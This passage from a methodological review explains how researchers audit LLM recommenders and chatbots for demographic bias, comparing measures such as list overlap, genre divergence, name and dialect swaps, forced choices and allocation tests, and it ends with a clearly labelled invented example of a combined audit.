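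They then tried three instructions meant to reduce bias. One told the model that it was an unbiased recommender, another told it to reflect on possible biases, and the third told it to be fair with regard to a named attribute, such as gender. The 74% fall in SNSV mentioned earlier was for age in Llama's job recommendations. For gender in job recommendations, the instructions often made SNSR worse:

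| | No instruction | Unbiased role | Reflect on bias | Named attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |

Each score compares labelled and neutral lists produced under the same instruction, so the instruction changed the neutral lists used as the baseline as well as the labelled ones. The instruction could also make recommendations worse. Asking Llama to reflect on bias cut its accuracy on news from 0.61 to 0.46, as measured by how closely the categories of the recommended stories matched those of stories the user had clicked on.

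On news, the instruction to be fair about gender lowered SNSR from 0.223 to 0.195 for Gemma and from 0.138 to 0.091 for Llama, so by that measure it worked. But when Rotar and colleagues examined the stories, they found that combining this instruction with the word "her" produced a disproportionate number about women, such as stories on women's sports and achievements. The results for "him" and "them" were largely unchanged. The user's reading history was the same in every version, so the instruction to ignore gender had led the models to recommend stories based on the user's gender.

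They detected this by counting male and female words in the headlines, using a measure from Rekabsaz and Schedl's audit of search results. The method takes little effort and shows the direction of a skew, which the overlap between lists can't show. But it doesn't work for job titles, which rarely contain gendered words, and it can't distinguish a report on a women's football final from a sexist joke.

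### Comparing genres instead of titles

Das and Sakib measured content by genre. They asked several models for 25 films, songs or books for imaginary people, such as Ashley, a 40-year-old female chef, and had GPT assign each title to a genre. They then calculated each group's share of a genre:

share = titles of that genre recommended to the group / titles of that genre recommended to all groups

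GPT's romantic film recommendations were split 0.65 to 0.35 between women and men. Among students the split was 0.88 to 0.12, while male and female dancers received about the same number of romantic films. An average over all occupations would hide both extremes.

These shares describe one genre at a time. To compare the whole mix, Das and Sakib use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the genre shares in two groups' lists and M is the average of the two, then

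JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log(P/M) over the genres. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for lists with no genre in common. If one group's list is 80% action and 20% romance, and the other's is the reverse, the divergence is 0.28.

This measure and Jaccard similarity can lead to opposite conclusions. Two lists with no films in common but the same mix of genres have a Jaccard similarity of 0, which looks like extreme bias, and a divergence of 0, which looks like none. For someone worried that women are being steered toward romances, the genres matter more. But comparing genres doesn't distinguish a list of acclaimed thrillers from a list of terrible ones. The results also depend on labels from GPT, which was one of the models under test.

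Das and Sakib compared the groups directly, without a neutral list, and had the same problem that Deldjoo and Di Noia found in FaiRLLM. A split of 0.65 to 0.35 shows that the model treats women and men differently, but not whether women wanted more romances or men missed some they would have enjoyed. Dropping the neutral list removes doubts about whether it was neutral, but to show harm, the auditor still needs evidence about what users want or how the recommendations affect them.

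### Should the label matter at all?

The argument so far has assumed that tailoring is good if users like the results. Some researchers go further and argue that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that the field has focused too much on ignoring group differences and so has overlooked legitimate reasons to recognize them, such as historical discrimination. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) treats recognizing differences as a complement to equal treatment, and gives the example of deliberately recruiting lecturers from under-represented groups. On this view, a model that gave everyone the neutral list could be unfair to people whose needs differ from the default.

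But *Fairness through Difference Awareness* warns that in the wrong situation, treating groups differently is discrimination and makes the differences between them seem fixed. People disagree about which situations those are. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) asked 491 Americans whether suggested replies to messages should adapt to clues about identity, such as names, countries and dialect. Those in favour mentioned manners, cultural differences and local knowledge. Those against worried about false assumptions, or thought adapting was unnecessary or too difficult for software.

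People were more willing for replies to adapt to writing style than to names, and were split over dialect. About 39% of those asked about names said that software should never infer gender from a name. Lucy and colleagues observe that people can see a stereotype in what someone else considers a social norm, and some of the replies that participants wrote illustrate this. Shown a message about visiting family in Eritrea, one person replaced a bland suggested reply with advice to go on a safari.

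*Biased or Personalized?* (2026) takes a similar view of software that chatbots write for users. It finds that personal details can affect a program's content, design and code structure, and argues that whether this counts as help or bias depends on how users see it. That gives users a say, but a user who sees only one version can't tell what the chatbot would have written for someone else.

A simpler rule is to tailor results to a user's group only when the user asks. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* adopts this rule, following Kantharuban and colleagues, because existing tests of voice assistants contradict one another. Some reward a model for adapting to a speaker's gender without being asked, while others penalize the same behaviour as stereotyping. The paper's own test of gender personalization uses cases with little room for stereotypes. For example, a model asked to take the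 speaker's voice into account has to choose between a men's razor and a women's razor that are otherwise identical. Eight models mostly did poorly at this when they had only the voice to identify the user's group. Stating the user's age or gender in text improved their performance, but it also strengthened stereotypes in a separate test where nobody had asked for tailoring.

Under this rule, the user's wording matters more than the size of the change. A user who writes "I am a female fan of" a singer states her gender but doesn't ask the system to use it, so a list that changed because of the label would count as stereotyped even if she liked it. Someone who writes "What do women my age enjoy?" is asking the system to use her gender and age. Many real requests fall in between. For example, someone who tells a chatbot that she is a 70-year-old Muslim woman before asking for films presumably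 has some reason for mentioning it.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* suggests using the user's own history instead of labels, which would avoid much of this difficulty. But a history can narrow results too. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary answers with answers personalized through a user profile or memories retrieved from past use. With either kind of personalization, every model left out more of the useful options, and the missing options differed between groups of users.

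## What does comparing groups directly show, and what does it miss?

Comparing groups directly doesn't require a neutral list, so nobody has to decide whether an unlabelled request is neutral. The auditor keeps the request the same and changes only the label, name or dialect that signals the user's group. They can then compare the items in each list, as pair overlap does, or a number calculated from each list, such as how many Indian restaurants it contains.

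### How much difference to allow

Fayyazi and colleagues state the idea as a rule in *FACTER*. Let Ŷ(x, a) be the recommendation for a user with history x and attribute a. Changing only the attribute, from a to a′, should then satisfy

‖Ŷ(x, a) − Ŷ(x, a′)‖ ≤ δ

The left side is the distance between the two outputs, and δ is the largest distance allowed. Distance here means difference in meaning, so two different thrillers can count as close even though their Jaccard similarity is 0.

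The rule doesn't say how large δ should be. Fayyazi and colleagues set a limit with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to work out what is normal. They give the output for each past user a score:

score = distance from an item known to suit the user + 0.7 × largest distance from the outputs for similar users in other groups

The limit is a high percentile of these scores, and any later output that scores above it counts as a violation. When the system finds a violation, it adds it to the prompt as an example to avoid. On 750 test cases from MovieLens, an unmodified model produced 112 violations, and the full method produced 5 after three rounds.

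A limit set this way reflects what is usual for the model, which may not be fair. If the model treated men and women very differently in past cases, large differences count as normal and the limit is high. The score also mixes inaccuracy with group difference, so a bad recommendation can count as a violation even if every group gets the same one. Fayyazi and colleagues write that the limit tightens after each violation, but their main formula leaves it unchanged and a version in their appendix loosens it.

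### The same chat under another name

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, used this feature to compare groups on real requests. The team took the opening messages that paying users had sent in about 1.1 million chats between late 2023 and January 2024. Six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, then answered the same messages again with different names stored, such as Ashley or Anthony.

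GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without being shown which name had produced each answer. It classified each pair by whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would.

Some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a share p of the answers to women are about early childhood education, and a share q of the answers to men. A random pair gives education to the woman and engineering to the man with probability p(1 − q), and the reverse with probability q(1 − p). Eloundou and colleagues subtract the second from the first:

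p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

If both shares are 50%, a quarter of pairs look stereotyped, a quarter look like the opposite, and the net score is 0. The net score is much more sensitive than overlap, which depends only on the square of p − q. But someone has to decide in advance which direction counts as the stereotype.

Eloundou and colleagues found that the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes on random chats was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when asked to write a story. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly between men and women. When the researchers tested four of the models before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, they found rates roughly 3 to 12 times as high.

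Ratings for race were generally lower than for gender. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Of the tasks rated, this one is also the most similar to those in the literature on recommenders. The evidence on race is weaker, though, because GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of human judges at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names.

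Small changes in wording also affected the result here. Ashley and Anthony got different mixes of projects when the request said "5 simple projects", but the same mix when it said "some simple projects".

Eloundou and colleagues vary users' names because chatbots often know them, social scientists have long used names to study discrimination, and Muslim participants in one survey cited their names as a likely cause of unfair treatment. They don't explain why they have no nameless user as a control. A plausible reason is that their judge has to match two answers to two groups, and people don't hold stereotypes about users without names.

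The omission matters because ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats. The study can't show whether the answers in the other 85% were closer to those women would have got or those men would have got. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that not everyone shares a name and that other information probably also affects fairness. For example, if a woman's stored name is changed to Anthony, her message keeps its topic and style, so the comparison can't detect a bias triggered by either.

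### When every request has a dialect

A request can leave out the user's name, but it has to be in some dialect. This is probably why Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, compared Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English with each other, although they don't give this reason.

Six models received a list of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and chose 20. The researchers asked 30 questions in total across the three dialects, each with 20 different samples of restaurants. The table shows how many more Indian restaurants the models chose, on average, when the question was in one of the other dialects than when it was in American English. It includes only the models that chose significantly more for at least one of those dialects.

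| | Indian English | Hindi-English mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.78 | 5.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.09 | 2.54 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.08 | not significant |

OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, were the least sensitive to dialect. The larger one showed no significant effect, and the smaller one chose *fewer* Indian restaurants for the Hindi-English mixture than for American English. Venkateswaran and colleagues suggest that these models reason better and so recognise that the questions mean the same thing. The result may also reflect a smaller sample of replies from these models. The team discarded any reply without exactly 20 names, and the degrees of freedom in their tests, which rise with the number of usable replies, were 303 for gpt-oss and 1,112 for Llama.

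The Mistral result is doubtful for another reason. The paper reports that the effect of dialect differed between the two Mistral models, with p below 0.0001, but the test statistic printed beside it (F = 1.73) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

A second test used Walmart products from seven categories. With the Hindi-English mixture, Llama 3.1 70B chose more sports, home, clothing and exercise products than with either of the other dialects. Because the list always had 20 places, these additions had to displace products from other categories, and the list included fewer personal care and beauty products.

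The request isn't quite the same in each dialect. In the paper's example, "Where's a good place to eat?" becomes a question that also mentions dying of hunger and wanting tasty food. The models also received a new random sample of restaurants for each dialect. This shouldn't favour one dialect on average, so it does little harm to the counts. But it means the overlap between paired lists can't be used to measure the effect of dialect, because two lists drawn from different candidates would share few names even if dialect had no effect.

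A difference of 5.9 restaurants also doesn't show which dialect gets a skewed list. A random choice of 20 would contain ten Indian restaurants on average. If American users got 10 and Hindi-English users got 15.9, the Hindi-English users' list would be skewed, but the same difference could arise if American users got 4.1 and Hindi-English users got 10, and then the American users' list would be skewed. The auditor has to compare each group's list with the pool to distinguish these cases, as the older audit of Twitter search did.

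### When one group serves as the reference

Some direct comparisons use one group as the baseline instead of a neutral list. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products for each of 15 combinations of race and gender, using five races and three genders. They collected 15 replies per group, or 225 in all, and looked for words that distinguished each group's products from those for White people or men.

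Their main method, called Marked Words, comes from earlier work on stereotypes. In that work, the majority or dominant group is "unmarked", meaning that people tend to mention it only when it differs from what they expect, and every other group is "marked". Xu and colleagues adopt this division and treat White people and men as the unmarked groups. For each word, the method calculates the odds of its appearing in a group's text:

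odds = (c + α) / (C − c + 1 − α)

Here c is the number of times the word appears in a group's text, C is the total number of words in that text, and α is the word's share of both groups' text together. Adding α prevents a division by zero when a word never appears. The method subtracts the logarithm of the unmarked group's odds from the logarithm of the marked group's odds, then divides the difference by its standard error to get a z-score. A word counts as distinctive if its z-score is above 1.96.

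In the paper's teaching example, "rice" accounts for 14 of 28 words for Asian women and none of 12 for White men. Its share of all the text, α, is 14/40, or 0.35. The odds are 14.35/14.65, or 0.98, for Asian women and 0.35/12.65, or 0.028, for White men. The difference between the logarithms is 3.57 and the standard error is 1.75, so z is 2.03 and "rice" only just passes. (Xu and colleagues get 2.28, partly because they count 25 words for Asian women instead of 28.)

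In the real data, the distinctive words included "hair", "oil" and "beard" for Black people, "facial", "tea" and "rice" for Asian people, and "headphones" and "smartwatch" for White people. No word was distinctive for Latino people.

The table and the text report different results for gender. In the table, men's distinctive words include "electric" and "shaver", and women have none. In the text, men have none, and women's include "headphones" and "smartwatch". But the words given for women in the text are exactly those listed for White people in the table, so the text probably describes the wrong group.

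The choice of reference group determines which pairs the auditor compares. Within a pair, swapping the reference only reverses the sign of the difference. Five races form ten pairs, and using White people as the reference covers only four of them, so Black people are never compared with Asian people. The finding for Latino people means only that their products weren't detectably different from those for White people, so the products for both groups could still be stereotyped.

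The prompt is a bigger problem than the reference group. It named a demographic group and asked GPT-4o to explain why members of that group would need or benefit from each product. When GPT-4o answered "hair oil", it was following an instruction to tailor its list, so the study can't show that the model would do the same for a Black user who only mentioned her race.

### What a comparison between groups leaves out

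If women and men get different films, comparing their lists can't show whether the model altered the list for women, for men or for both. It also can't show what users who don't mention their group receive.

Comparing groups also misses any fault that all the groups share, such as recommending the same five unaffordable universities to everybody. Finding such a fault requires an outside standard, like the employment figures used in the audits of image search.

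Comparing eight groups with each other gives 28 pairs. This takes no extra requests, because every pair comes from the same eight lists, but it does require a stricter threshold for significance. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.002 for 28 tests, and to about 0.006 for the eight tests that compare each group with a neutral list.

An average over many requests can also hide differences that cancel out. In *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) built a set of about 870 gendered questions on education, jobs, personal finance and health from posts on sites such as Reddit and Quora. They measured how much information men and women received, partly by asking GPT-4o to compare the answers.

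Prabhune and colleagues found no significant difference between the answers men and women got on any subject as a whole. On most individual questions, though, one answer was substantially better, sometimes the man's and sometimes the woman's. They argue that this matters because a person usually asks one question, and a woman who gets a poor answer about her pension isn't helped by another woman's good answer about her knee.

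Averages can hide bias on single questions, but the study's evidence for such bias is weaker than it looks. Two answers written for the same man would also differ, and a judge would often prefer one of them. Chance differences like these would favor men on some questions and women on others and cancel out on average, which is the pattern the study found. To tell bias from chance, an auditor would have to repeat each question several times and check whether the same gender keeps getting the better answer.

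### Showing the model both groups at once

In all of these studies, the auditor gives the model one user at a time and compares the results across groups afterwards. Another kind of audit tests a different behaviour by putting two groups in the same prompt and asking the model to choose between them.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, rewrote existing tests of social bias to ask each question both about people separately and as a choice between them. In their example, a school needs a maths teacher. In the separate version, the model answers yes or no to "Should the school hire Mary?" and then to the same question about James. In the other version, it chooses between Mary and James. The prompt contains nothing about their qualifications. The researchers ran every choice in both orders, because models often favour an option for its position.

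The score is a parity gap. For separate questions, this is the rate of "yes" for one group minus the rate for the other. For choices, it is one group's share of the choices minus the other's. Zero means equal treatment, and 1 means one group always wins. The table shows results from a test in which someone receives something good. The first column shows only the size of the gap. In the other columns, positive figures mean the model preferred women.

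| | Asked separately | Asked to choose | Asked to choose, without reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Llama 3.1 70B treated men and women identically when asked about them separately, but it picked the woman nearly nine times in ten when forced to choose between them. Marcuzzi and colleagues found this pattern, in varying strength, across the 19 open models they tested, and it was generally stronger in larger models. Asking a model to reason step by step usually strengthened its preference. When the prompt contained enough information to identify a right answer, the results from the two ways of asking did not differ significantly.

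Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that forcing a model to choose between candidates exposes a prejudice that asking about each one separately hides. They recommend forced choices for audits and advise companies to avoid them in products. But a slight preference, which is less alarming, could explain some of the gap. Suppose a model considers both candidates suitable but finds Mary slightly better. Asked separately, it says yes to both, and the gap is 0. Asked to choose, it picks Mary every time, and the gap is 1. A forced choice is therefore good at revealing a preference but poor at showing its size.

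They also let the models decline to answer, and describe the effect on the remaining choices as marginal. The effect was not marginal on BBQ, a set of questions with ambiguous contexts. The models declined at least 80% of the time there, and the preference among the remaining answers fell by more than five percentage points in nine of the ten main models.

Which design is more realistic depends on the product. Someone who asks a chatbot for film recommendations describes one person, so comparing separate lists matches what users experience. A side-by-side test is more realistic for a program that ranks job applicants, because it compares them with each other.

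### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Audits of allocation decisions have used both designs and reached conflicting results. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) examined whether the difference in design explains the conflict. Lukk wrote 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using names to signal each writer's race and gender. Fourteen models rated the appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked them in small groups, and divided $10,000 among the people in each group.

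Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher than White claimants when models rated appeals one at a time, but ranked 0.067 places lower when models compared appeals side by side. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants in the ratings, with no difference in the rankings. The same models could therefore look biased in either direction depending on the method, though all of these effects are tiny.

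When the appeals differed only in the names, nearly every model gave everyone the same amount of money. When each name came with a different story, the average difference between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that models may recognise the names-only version as a test of bias, but also allows that equal shares are simply the right answer when only the names differ.

Chance may account for part of that increase. The figures are averages of the *size* of each model's gap, whichever group it favours, and random variation can only push such an average up. A model that splits the money equally has no random variation, but once the stories differ, the amounts do too, and the groups' averages will differ somewhat even if the names have no effect. A placebo would show how large that difference is.

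Vohra and Ravikiran included one in their audit of hiring, lending and medical triage. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and did not find Lukk's reversal. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White applicants, about half the difference Lukk had found, and the result was not significant after correction. Extra hiring data ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 places. The lending and triage data were too noisy to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants.

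The two studies are compatible because they differ in subject, models and rules. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, whereas Lukk asked for a ranking, which forces a model to break the tie between four identical appeals. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's appeals through their system, both effects were in the same direction as in his study, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

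The researchers' checks on their own method are as useful as their main result. Applicants listed first in the prompt gained 0.11 places from their position alone, so an audit that always listed the White applicant first would show a false advantage for White applicants. The researchers also added known gaps to the data to test whether they could detect them. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. In a side test with reworded instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the researchers then noticed that the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. After they corrected this, the difference was 0.01.

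### An audit that combines the comparisons

An auditor can get most of what these methods offer from a single set of requests. Suppose a chatbot gives career advice to people who have lost their jobs. The auditor writes 200 requests, each describing a different person's skills and asking for ten occupations. The auditor then sends each request in six versions: without a label, with each of four races, and with the placebo "left-handed". Each version is sent twice, for a total of 2,400 requests. Every description appears with every label, so the skills are the same across groups.

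The results in the table are invented. The similarities are averages over the 200 requests, and the figures in italics are rerun overlaps. The last column counts the occupations in each list of ten that pay more than the national median, according to official statistics.

| | No label | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Well-paid occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | *0.70* | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 5.0 |
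| White | | *0.70* | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.1 |
| Black | | | *0.69* | 0.66 | 0.35 | 3.8 |
| Hispanic | | | | *0.70* | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Asian | | | | | *0.68* | 6.2 |

Reruns overlap by only 0.70 because of noise, so the baseline for the other figures is 0.70 rather than 1. The list for the placebo, "left-handed", has a similarity of 0.67 to the unlabelled list (this figure is not in the table). Adding "White" therefore changes the advice no more than adding "left-handed" does.

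The similarities in the top row show which groups' lists the default resembles. People who don't mention their race get nearly the same advice as people who say they are White, while the other three groups' lists are much further from the default. SNSR is 0.18. But the top row doesn't show that those three groups' lists differ from one another, because their similarities to the default are almost equal.

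For that, the auditor needs the pair overlaps in the rows below. Black and Hispanic users get nearly the same advice, with an overlap close to that of a rerun. Asian users get very different advice from both, and an overlap of 0.35 means the lists share only about half of their occupations. These figures describe how the chatbot treats people who state their race, and the auditor can calculate them without sending another request.

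The similarities don't show which group is worse off. The Black and Asian lists are equally far from the default, but one has 1.2 fewer well-paid occupations and the other has 1.2 more. Only the external standard reveals this difference. It is also needed to detect a fault that affects everyone, because all the similarities could be perfect even if every list contained only two well-paid occupations.

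Pay is one of several standards. An auditor might instead count the occupations for which the person is already qualified, and a list could do well by one standard and badly by the other. The auditor should ideally choose the standard and the pairs of groups to compare before seeing the results, since even four groups give six pairs.

Before reporting that two groups did equally well, the auditor should add a known difference to the data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, and check that the analysis detects it. For example, replacing one well-paid occupation with a badly paid one in every fifth list for Hispanic users should lower their average number of well-paid occupations per list by 0.2. If the analysis can't detect that change, finding no difference between two groups doesn't rule out a real one of the same size.
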